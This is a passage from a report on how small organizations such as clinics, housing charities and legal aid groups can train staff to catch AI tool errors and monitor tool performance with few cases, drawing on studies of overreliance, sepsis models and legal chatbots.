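The rule also assumes that the organization knows how accurate its tool is. The radiographers' AI had done well in its developers' tests but then got 43% of the hospital examinations wrong. A clinic that trusted those test results and told its staff not to override the AI would have made a serious mistake.

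For the housing charity, it is unclear what it would mean for a tool to be better than the overseer. Whether a family with a sick child needs a home more than a woman leaving a violent partner is partly a moral question, unlike whether a patient has an infection. A tool might predict who will be homeless in six months more accurately than a caseworker could. That would be a good reason to take its prediction seriously, but the charity would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

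## Whether training makes non-specialists better overseers

Lawmakers mostly rely on training to make overseers competent. The EU AI Act requires training for anyone who oversees a high-risk system, and Colorado requires it for anyone who reviews an adverse decision. Neither law specifies what the training should achieve.

### Knowledge, trust and telling right from wrong

After a course on AI, people may know more about it, trust it less, or be better at telling its right outputs from its wrong ones. Only the last makes them better at checking outputs. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes trust, a state of mind, from overreliance, a behavior.

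Lower trust can even make decisions worse. Suppose a tool that chooses between two answers is right 90% of the time, and a caseworker accepts 85% of its correct outputs and overrides 35% of its wrong ones. Together they are right 80% of the time. After a training course, the caseworker trusts the tool less and overrides it 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. They catch 45% of the errors but accept only 75% of the correct outputs, so their combined accuracy falls to 72%.

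In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured the first two results but not the third. They recruited 313 US adults online and analyzed data from 274. About half played the part of a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating sample answers and picking the responses that would earn the highest reward. The others watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a reason, or steered them toward a particular hotel.

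Players rated their own AI literacy higher than non-players did (55.2 points out of 70, against 51.4). Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The game also lowered the chatbot's odds of persuading someone by 42%, which is useful against a scam. But players were also harder to persuade about the genuine charity, and nobody had to spot a factual error, so the trial doesn't show that players would catch a wrong score or diagnosis.

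Two other studies suggest that people's views of AI do not always match how well they handle its output. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested whether lowering readers' trust in AI beforehand would protect them from a misleading AI-written article. Readers became more skeptical of AI in general, but the article influenced them about as much as it would have otherwise, according to a review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026). In a study of French pupils described below, questionnaires about AI did not reliably predict how well the pupils handled a chatbot's answers. A clinic that ends its training with a survey of staff confidence would therefore learn little about how well staff can oversee the tool.

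### Trials of general AI courses

The most demanding course in these studies taught doctors in Pakistan for 20 hours about what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 of these doctors. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

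Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. It was probably larger on the three cases with errors, since the other three recommendations were sound. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some doctors in the second group may never have seen the errors.

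The trial can't show whether the course failed, because all 44 doctors had taken it and there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained doctors might have lost more, perhaps 25 points. The trial does show that a serious problem remained after 20 hours of good general instruction, even among people with medical degrees.

A shorter course had a similar limitation. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Using it made 65 of them more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported being influenced by it more than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They apparently noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement.

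Training can also change how people use a tool without improving the decision. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied how chatbots tend to agree with their users. Sixty people with little chatbot experience ranked items by their usefulness in a survival scenario, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then revised it. Some learned general tips for writing prompts, while others learned to leave their own assumptions out of the prompt and ask for criticism. With the second group, the chatbot became less likely to repeat a user's mistake at the same place in the ranking. It still repeated the mistakes themselves about as often, and the group's final rankings were not significantly more accurate.

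### When "training" means medical training

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians each assessed the records of four real children, two of them with help from an AI tool. The effect of a wrong suggestion from the tool depended on whether the clinician had completed medical training. None of the participants had any formal education in AI, so the study is not evidence for AI courses.

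When the tool was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%. Judging from the percentages, only ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, with trainees getting none of four right and trained clinicians four of six. With so few cases, the study adds only a little to the evidence from mammograms and tutoring that domain knowledge offers some protection against a tool's errors. When the tool was right, the trained clinicians did worse than the trainees (56% against 69%), perhaps because they overrode it more often.

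Leroy and colleagues recommend AI literacy training but did not test it. A small organization might do better to teach its overseers more about the work the tool supports. A volunteer at the housing charity who learns how eviction notices work can recognize a wrong score that a lecture on language models would not help them see.

### Warnings

A warning costs almost nothing, so it appeals to organizations that can't afford a training course. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) randomly assigned 186 medical students to see or not see this warning while ChatGPT disagreed with their diagnoses. Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it.

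This evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers wrote cases in which either diagnosis was defensible, so a student who changed their mind wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The students also already rarely followed the advice, so a warning couldn't make them much more cautious. Still, Blanchard and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reviewing a wider set of studies, in which general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of any measure.

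More specific information seems to work better. In an experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues, learning where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch errors on three kinds of task. For the clinic, "the note-taker often confuses these two blood pressure drugs" is likely to be more useful than "AI can make mistakes", because the doctor then knows which line to reread and has no added reason to doubt the rest of the note.

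### Practice with feedback

People can learn how far to trust an AI, but they seem to need someone to tell them when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered difficult questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. Some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

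Daily use of a tool may teach an overseer very little. Unlike a nurse, who often finds out what happened to a patient, a caseworker rarely hears what became of a family the charity turned away, and could make such decisions for ten years without being corrected.

However, the participants mainly learned whether to believe a particular chatbot at all. Overseers have a harder task, because a typical tool is right most of the time and they have to find its mistakes. Feedback on mostly correct outputs could teach them to accept everything.

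The best evidence that a short course can improve this kind of judgment comes from schoolchildren. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, compared 76 French pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. The workshop explained how language models fail and had pupils practice predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the response and trying again. Two days later, both groups worked on six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half of the prompts left out important information.

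Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group, but accepted good prompts at about the same rate. When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher. Overseers need the same combination of more doubt where it is justified and about the same trust elsewhere. But the school assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, and nobody checked what the pupils remembered a month later.

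### General courses and practice on the organization's own cases

None of these studies compares a general AI course with practice on a deployer's own past cases, so the argument for such practice is indirect. In the studies with better results, participants were told where a tool fails, received the right answers or practiced judging outputs. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) adds some support from a simulated surveillance task. Participants benefited most from knowing how a particular AI made decisions and what it did better or worse than they did. The paper recommends combining written documentation, structured practice and free experimentation.

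A general course can still teach staff not to paste applicants' letters into a free chatbot, and it remains useful when the organization changes vendors. Stopping a tool and reporting a fault depend largely on knowing the procedure, so simple instruction may be enough for those tasks. In one Romanian hospital, nurses who knew more about AI law were more likely to follow the procedures for an AI early-warning system, according to *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*. But the study surveyed the nurses only once, so it can't establish that training caused the difference.

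### One afternoon a year at the clinic

Suppose the clinic can spare one afternoon a year for a seeded-error exercise. One of the doctors picks 30 old messages for which the right priority is now clear and removes the names. The triage tool's label is correct on 24 and wrong on six. Some of the six wrong labels are real mistakes that the clinic has noticed, and the doctor makes up the rest. The nurse goes through all 30 messages at normal speed, accepts or overrides each label and writes down a reason. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends training clinicians with simulations that include deliberately wrong AI advice, though it does not test this method.

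The doctor should wait until the end to reveal the answers. Immediate feedback might teach the nurse more, but the score would then mix what the nurse could do beforehand with what they learned along the way.

Six errors are enough to reveal a serious weakness but too few to measure a reviewer's skill precisely. The table compares a reviewer who catches 40% of errors in the long run, roughly the rate for the car buyers Mishra and colleagues studied, with one who catches 80%.

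| Errors caught out of six | Chance for a reviewer who catches 40% | Chance for a reviewer who catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 54% | 2% |
| 3 | 28% | 8% |
| 4 | 14% | 25% |
| 5 or 6 | 4% | 66% |

The clinic has good reason to worry if the nurse catches only two of the six errors, but it can't conclude much from a score of four. Even catching all six is compatible with a long-run rate as low as 54%, using a standard 95% confidence interval. Improvement from year to year is even harder to detect. A reviewer whose long-run rate stays at 60% would score at least two points higher on the second test than on the first about 19% of the time, by chance.

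The 24 correct labels matter too, because a nurse who overrides everything would catch all six errors. Even a nurse who catches five errors and wrongly overrides only two correct labels could add more errors than they fix in daily use. If the tool is right 95% of the time and the nurse keeps to the same rates, then in every 1,000 messages they would fix about 42 labels and wrongly change about 79. The doctor should also record the direction of each mistake, since moving an urgent message down the list is much worse than answering a routine one early.

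The nurse will probably also catch more errors in the exercise than in ordinary work, because the nurse knows that the pile contains errors and has no patients waiting. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. The exercise can include only the kinds of error that somebody at the clinic has noticed or thought of. If nobody has realized that the tool regularly misreads messages from patients who write in a second language, the doctor will not think to plant that error.

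The discussion afterwards may be more useful than the score. If the nurse and the other doctor both miss the message in which a patient calls chest pain "a bit of tightness", the clinic can make a rule that someone rereads every message mentioning the chest. It has also learned a specific way the tool fails, which is the kind of information that helped people in the studies above.

The same method works for the note-taker, with mistakes planted in draft notes. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* (Colson and Ballard, 2026) offers medical teachers a toolkit for checking AI text claim by claim, which would suit a mostly accurate note with one wrong dose.

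Training could make staff lose confidence in a good tool. In a preregistered experiment with 577 people, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found that people used an AI diagram tool less after seeing it make more errors (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*). A fifth of the labels in the clinic's exercise are wrong, which may be many times the tool's real error rate. The doctor should tell the nurse this before they go back to the inbox.

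### Time, turnover and volunteers

A 20-hour course for all 12 people at the housing charity would take 240 hours, or about six weeks of one person's full-time work. A volunteer who gives three hours a week would spend nearly seven weeks of that time on the course. The clinic's exercise might take ten hours: three each for the nurse and the second doctor, and four for the doctor who prepares the cases. Preparation will take much longer if nobody has kept a record of the tool's mistakes. An association could share this work among its members.

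Turnover is a bigger problem for a yearly session than for a large organization's rolling program. If the clinic's only nurse leaves a month after the exercise, the replacement could oversee the triage tool for 11 months without any practice. The clinic can avoid this by keeping the 30 cases and using them in a new employee's first week. Staff who have seen the cases need new ones because they may remember the answers. A major update to the tool may also make the old errors irrelevant.

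The charity doesn't have to train everyone to the same level. It could have two caseworkers practice on past applications, so that one can cover when the other is on holiday, and let only them accept or override scores. Volunteers could get a half-hour briefing on what not to type into a chatbot and whom to tell if something looks wrong.

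## Monitoring a tool's performance with few cases

Practicing on planted errors may help a nurse judge individual messages, but some faults can be found only by counting across many outputs. A small organization may not have enough cases to do this.

### Faults that show only in aggregate

If an update raised the error rate of the clinic's triage tool from 5% to 10%, the nurse would expect two wrong labels in a batch of 20 messages instead of one. But about a quarter of batches would have had two or more even before the update, so a batch with two would not seem unusual.

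A tool can also work worse for one group of people. Sánchez describes an audit of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past spending on a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients had received less spending than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. The auditors had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. A doctor looking at one patient's score would have had no reason to object to it.

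Staff also notice false alarms more easily than misses. If the triage tool marks a prescription request as urgent, the nurse opens it at once and sees the mistake, but a message about chest pain that the tool marks as routine waits in the queue with the others.

### Drift

A tool's performance can drift even if the clinic changes nothing. A vendor might replace the language model behind the triage tool. Patients might learn that certain words get a faster reply and start using them for everything. A flu season might fill the inbox with symptoms that were rare in testing. A good test result can therefore go out of date. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* describes a validation as only a snapshot in time.

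The cases a tool handles can change quickly, as they did when COVID-19 arrived. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average.

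The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. The nurses did not need technical expertise to notice the problem. The study did not measure accuracy, so the alerts may have been as accurate as before but too numerous to handle.

### The rule of three

The most direct way to monitor a tool is to reread a random sample of its outputs. Suppose the clinic checks 20 of the triage tool's labels and finds no errors. The tool's true error rate could still be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. This figure comes from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* checks without an error. The rule works because a tool with error rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting *n* labels in a row correct, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*.

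With 20 clean checks, the limit is about 15%. The clinic would need 60 to lower it to 5%, and 300 to lower it to 1%.

The rule assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error. If the reviewer catches only half of them, the limit doubles to about 6/*n*, so a tool that passes 20 checks without a detected error could still have an error rate of nearly 30%. The experiments on reliance suggest that half is a realistic detection rate for many people.

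### How many cases reveal a rise in errors

Suppose the clinic knows that its tool is normally wrong 5% of the time and wants to notice if the rate reaches 10%. By the usual convention, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. It looks only for increases, which makes this a one-sided test. With *p*₀ as the old error rate and *p*₁ as the new one, the number of cases it needs is approximately:

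*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

For a rise from 5% to 10%, this gives about 150 cases. The clinic would expect seven or eight errors among them at 5% and 15 at 10%, and would raise the alarm at about 12.

| Rise in error rate | Reviewed cases needed | Time at 20 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 7% | about 820 | nearly 3½ years |
| 5% to 10% | about 150 | 7½ months |
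| 5% to 15% | about 45 | just over 2 months |
| 5% to 20% | about 22 | just over 1 month |

The formula slightly underestimates the smaller sample sizes. A clinic that reviews 20 messages a month can still notice a disastrous update fairly soon, but it will need most of a year to notice that the error rate has doubled. If the tool labels 1,000 messages a month, it will have made about 375 extra errors by then.

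A hospital statistician would also need 150 cases. Technical expertise helps with drawing a random sample or choosing an efficient test, but it does not increase the number of patients available to study.

If the clinic accepts a 20% chance of a false alarm, it needs only about 76 cases, or just under four months' worth. That risk seems reasonable if a false alarm leads only to a call to the vendor and an afternoon of extra checking.

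Judging each month's 20 cases separately works less well. If the clinic raised an alarm whenever it found three or more errors in a month, it would have a 61% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when the tool had not changed. If the tool's error rate doubled, the clinic would miss the change in about two months out of three.

### Rare conditions

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a triage tool, because most messages are routine. The clinic mainly needs to know what share of urgent messages the tool misses, and only urgent messages count toward that share. If 2% of patients have the condition the tool is supposed to find, the clinic needs about 7,500 cases to include 150 patients who have it (150 ÷ 0.02). At 20 cases a month, that would take more than 31 years.

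The clinic could avoid most of the reading by starting from known emergencies. The doctors could list the patients who turned out to need urgent care, including those who went to an emergency room, and look up how the tool labeled their messages. With 1,000 messages a month, about 20 would be urgent, so the clinic could collect 150 urgent messages in seven and a half months without rereading the other 7,350. But it will not hear about every emergency, and a clinic with 200 messages a month would still need about three years to collect that many.

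### Results for one group

Suppose 10% of the housing charity's applicants apply in Spanish, and a caseworker rereads 20 random applications a month. About two of these will be in Spanish. If the error rate for Spanish applications rose from 5% to 10%, the charity would need to review 150 of them to detect the rise, which would take more than six years. If it did not know the normal error rate and had to compare Spanish applications with English ones, it would need about 170 in Spanish and 1,550 in English, which would take more than seven years.

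The charity can speed this up by choosing more Spanish applications to review. If it receives 200 applications a month, 20 will be in Spanish, and reviewing all of them would bring the time back to seven and a half months. But the caseworker would have no time to check applications from disabled people or large families, and each of those groups needs its own 150 cases.

Under the EU AI Act's monitoring duty, the charity could follow vendor instructions to count errors by language every quarter and still learn almost nothing about the tool's errors on Spanish applications. It would review 60 random applications in a quarter, about six of them in Spanish. Even if it found no errors in those six, the true error rate for Spanish applications could be as high as 39%.

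Comparing the scores themselves is much easier, because nobody has to decide whether each score is right. Suppose scores typically vary by about 15 points (one standard deviation) and Spanish applications score five points lower on average. The charity could detect this gap with about 62 Spanish applications and 560 others, or roughly three months of records. The gap would give caseworkers a good reason to read some similar applications from both groups side by side, although it would not prove that the tool is unfair, since the two groups might differ in need.

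### What US hospitals manage

Hospitals have far more cases and staff than the three example organizations. The best evidence on how they monitor AI comes from the American Hospital Association's information technology survey, which asks hospitals what share of their predictive models they have evaluated using their own data. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analyzed the answers for ASTP, the federal office for health IT policy, in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. They found that 66% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2023 and 71% in 2024. The table shows how many of those hospitals evaluated their models.

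| Type of evaluation | 2023: all or most models | 2023: some or few | 2024: all or most models | 2024: some or few | 2024: "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 17% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 29% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| After deployment | not asked | not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The "don't know" answers are worrying because the survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT. If that person does not know whether anyone has tested the models for bias, the nurses who use them probably do not either.

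A better-known study of the 2023 survey, by Nong and colleagues, found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, as McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*. Chang and colleagues' headline figures are higher, at 80% and 73%, almost certainly because the two teams counted different things. Chang's figures include hospitals that evaluated only a few of their models, while Nong's nearly match the share that evaluated all or most of them. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025) quotes the conclusion of Nong's team that fewer than half of hospitals "systematically evaluated" their models for bias, which fits this explanation.

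Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, explicitly counted only hospitals that evaluated most or all of their models. In 2024, 66% of hospitals did so for accuracy, 53% did so for bias, and 53% monitored most or all of their models after deployment. These figures are a little lower than Chang's, perhaps because they also cover hospitals whose models are not built into the record system. About a third of the hospitals did none of the three consistently, and 47% did all three.

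The differences between types of hospital are large. The figures below come from ASTP's breakdown and appear to use the stricter "all or most models" measure.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 | After deployment, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 64% | 75% | 47% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% | 65% |
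| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| Uses the leading record-software vendor | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another vendor | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% | 49% |

Independence seems to matter more than size. In 2024, the gap in accuracy testing was 9 points between the smallest and largest hospitals but 35 points between independent hospitals and those in a system. A small hospital in a system can presumably use the system's analysts and combine its cases with those of the system's other hospitals. Neither an independent hospital nor the clinic has these advantages.

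Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that build their own models are more likely to test them, which Nong and colleagues attribute to the similar skills both tasks require. But technical expertise does not guarantee consistent checks. In Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025), Nong said she had interviewed 13 academic medical centers, some of the best-resourced hospitals in the country. Some had a committee that reviewed every tool, while others basically left the decisions to one person. Only four described considering equity in any way.

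The survey figures probably overstate how much useful testing hospitals do. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only about half responded in 2024. The survey also did not ask how many cases an evaluation included, so a hospital that checked a model against 15 patients could truthfully say it had evaluated the model. The American Hospital Association (2026) is asking about AI again this year.

### The Epic sepsis model

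The sepsis model whose alerts rose in 2020 comes from Epic, the largest US vendor of hospital record software. Epic released it in 2018, and Sánchez notes that hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

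Researchers often measure such a model's performance by the chance that it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan team found 63%, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The team's definition of sepsis, which was closer to the one that Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use, may explain part of the gap.

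A later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), shows how a simple comparison of scores with outcomes can make a tool look better than it is. In a test on 77,000 patients, the model scored 87% when the researchers included its predictions from the whole hospital stay. It scored 62% when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model was apparently picking up signs, such as tests and antibiotics, that doctors already suspected sepsis.

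The housing charity could make the same mistake. If its scoring tool takes caseworkers' notes as input, a note that says "call today" may raise an applicant's score. The tool's scores would then seem to match the caseworkers' judgments impressively well. Someone with technical expertise would be more likely to ask what information the tool had been given when it produced each score.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. The new version scored 82% to 92%, broadly consistent with the 83% to 86% Epic had reported, while the original scored 65% to 84% at the same sites.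 But most of the new version's alerts were still false. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also differed between health systems. It was 14 out of 100 at one and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more patients than it expected. The study recommends that each health system validate the model locally. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

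Other Epic tools show a similar pattern. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction models did worse in outside tests than in the company's own tests, and their results varied widely between hospitals.

Local testing is much harder for small hospitals. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system over five and a half months. Under one definition of sepsis, the two academic centers had 2,427 cases, and the model scored 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 83%. The two smallest hospitals had only 31 cases between them in 11,215 visits, and the model scored 89%, with a wider interval of 82% to 94%. If those cases were evenly split,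 each small hospital would need more than four years to see 150 cases.

The hospital system had fitted the model to about 250,000 past visits. A hospital the size of the system's two smallest would take about 20 years to record that many visits. It might manage with fewer, but on its own it could hardly gather as much evidence as the larger system.

Dutta and colleagues also showed how much a tool's score can depend on the definition of an error. Across all nine hospitals, the same model scored 85%, 89% or 94% on the same patients under three common definitions of sepsis. The housing charity would face a worse version of this problem because "greatest need" has no standard definition. Its caseworkers should agree on what makes a ranking wrong before they start counting errors.

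### What a non-technical monitor can do

Despite these limits, a doctor or caseworker can do some useful monitoring without technical expertise. Each of the following methods misses something important.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reread a random sample every month | Frequent errors and unfamiliar kinds of error | Rare errors, modest changes and errors the reviewer would also make |
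| Count overrides | A sudden change in how often staff disagree with the tool | Wrong outputs that staff accept |
| Keep a log of complaints | Harm that somebody notices and reports | Harm to people who don't know about the tool or don't complain |
| Compare this year's figures with last year's | A shift in scores, alerts or outcomes | Faults that were there from the start, and the cause of a shift |

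The reviewer should take the sample at random, for instance by picking every fiftieth message, because staff who choose messages themselves tend to pick the odd-looking ones. Deciding on the right label before looking at the tool's also helps, since the tool's answer can bias the reviewer.

Some software records overrides automatically, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* recommends monitoring them, but the counts may barely change even when a tool becomes much less accurate. If a caseworker overrides 35% of a tool's wrong outputs and 15% of its correct ones, a doubling of the tool's error rate from 5% to 10% raises the override rate only from 16% to 17%. An organization would need about 8,400 decisions to detect this reliably. If the caseworker instead overrides 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones, the override rate rises from about 9% to 12.5%, and about 390 decisions would be enough.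 Override counts therefore work best where the overseer is already good at catching errors.

An organization can act on a single complaint. One credible report that the triage tool marked a stroke as routine is enough reason to investigate, and perhaps to suspend the tool. However, people can complain only about problems they can see. A clinic's patient may realize that a reply came too late, but a family that the charity turned away does not know how the tool ranked anyone else.

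Comparisons with last year need only simple figures, such as the share of messages marked urgent or the average score by language. Comparing the same months avoids mistaking flu season for a change in the tool's performance. If the share marked urgent rises from 3% to 6%, the nurse can notice without knowing why and ask the vendor whether anything has changed. A vendor's dashboard could calculate these figures, but there would still be too few cases if it showed only the clinic's own.

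Outcomes are harder to interpret than counts, because a useful tool changes them. Suppose the tool marks a message as urgent, the nurse calls at once, and the patient gets antibiotics and never needs to go to the hospital. In the records, this looks like a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes this as a general difficulty in judging medical prediction tools after hospitals start using them. A clinic that judged the tool only by how many "urgent" patients ended up in the hospital could conclude that the tool was getting worse when it was preventing harm.

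If the software allows it, the clinic can also save a set of old messages and rerun them through the tool after each update. Because the messages are the same, any change in a label must come from the tool, although some AI tools give slightly different answers each time. By the rule of three, 30 unchanged labels rule out only changes that affect more than about 10% of messages, while 300 lower that limit to about 1%. Staff don't have to reread messages whose labels stay the same. This method cannot detect drift that comes from new kinds of patients or messages.

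A small organization may want outside help to compare groups, but it probably doesn't need a full-time data scientist. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, a study of a model that predicts patients' health needs, concludes that a part-time statistical analyst can carry out such evaluations, even for a vendor's model. An analyst could set up the charity's comparison of scores by language once, and a caseworker could repeat it every few months. But only pooling cases with similar organizations would solve the shortage.

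There is little direct evidence on how well any of these methods work in daily use, and even less for small clinics and charities. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that the strongest evidence on monitoring AI after deployment came from a few studies, mostly in wealthy countries and often in radiology.

An organization can find some faults by examining how a tool works, without counting cases. *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, describes how clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, saw that a scheduling tool could harm their patients. The tool predicted who would miss an appointment from characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, then double-booked those patients' slots. If both patients came, each got less time with the clinician. The health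 system decided instead to offer likely no-shows flexible times, video visits and help with transportation or childcare. A two-doctor clinic could find this kind of problem without 150 cases by asking its vendor what information a tool uses and what it does with its predictions.

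## Chatbots that answer the public, and stopping them when they fail

A visitor to the advocacy group's website might ask its chatbot at 11 p.m. whether she has to attend a hearing, then act on the answer before anyone else has seen it. She asked because she didn't know, so she is unlikely to notice a mistake.

### Oversight without a reviewer

The organization has to oversee the chatbot before and after each conversation. It can limit what the chatbot may answer, read a sample of transcripts, give visitors a way to reach a human, and keep a way to switch the chatbot off.

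The strictest limit on a chatbot is to allow only answers that a person wrote in advance. A looser one is to have a language model answer only from approved documents, but the model does not always stick to them. Alaska's courts spent over a year building a chatbot on probate, the legal process of transferring a dead person's property. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), it was supposed to use only its knowledge base. Alaska has no law school, but when the team asked where to get legal help, the chatbot suggested the alumni network of one in the state.

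Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, describes how team members tested the chatbot by asking it 91 questions, recording each answer and judging its accuracy and clarity. This took too long, so they cut the list to 16 questions (the podcast's page gives 15), keeping some that the chatbot had answered wrongly, some that were complicated and some that people were likely to ask often. An immigration lawyer could write a similar list for the advocacy group in an afternoon, and a volunteer could rerun it after every update.

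A group can also start with chatbots for its own staff. *From Pilot to Practice* (Ayala, 2026) reports that Lone Star Legal Aid in Texas launched two internal chatbots in spring 2026 and was still preparing its public one in September. Lawyers can recognize chatbot errors that a client would miss.

Reading transcripts mostly takes knowledge of the subject. At Legal Aid of North Carolina, the communications chief and a staff attorney maintain the public chatbot, colleagues in each area of law keep its information accurate, and outside partners handle technical questions, according to the organization's *LIA Overview* (2025). Outsiders can help too. A Duke University class audited that chatbot's first six months and later examined a Nevada chatbot for people with family law or probate cases (Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues, *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot*, 2026). The class rated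 the answers in 1,462 Nevada sessions on a five-point scale. About 46% were "helpful and actionable" and 1% were "harmful", according to Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026).

If 1% of the advocacy group's conversations were harmful and someone read 50 at random each week, they would have a 39% chance of seeing a harmful one in a given week and an 87% chance over four weeks. With 300 conversations a week, about 12 visitors would have received harmful answers in those four weeks. Searching all transcripts for words such as "deadline", "detained" and "deport" would find some faults sooner. Columbia University's *AI for Justice* describes a chatbot for legal aid staff that sends conversations with terms such as "domestic violence" to a supervisor, and whose conversations attorneys also review weekly, monthly and quarterly.

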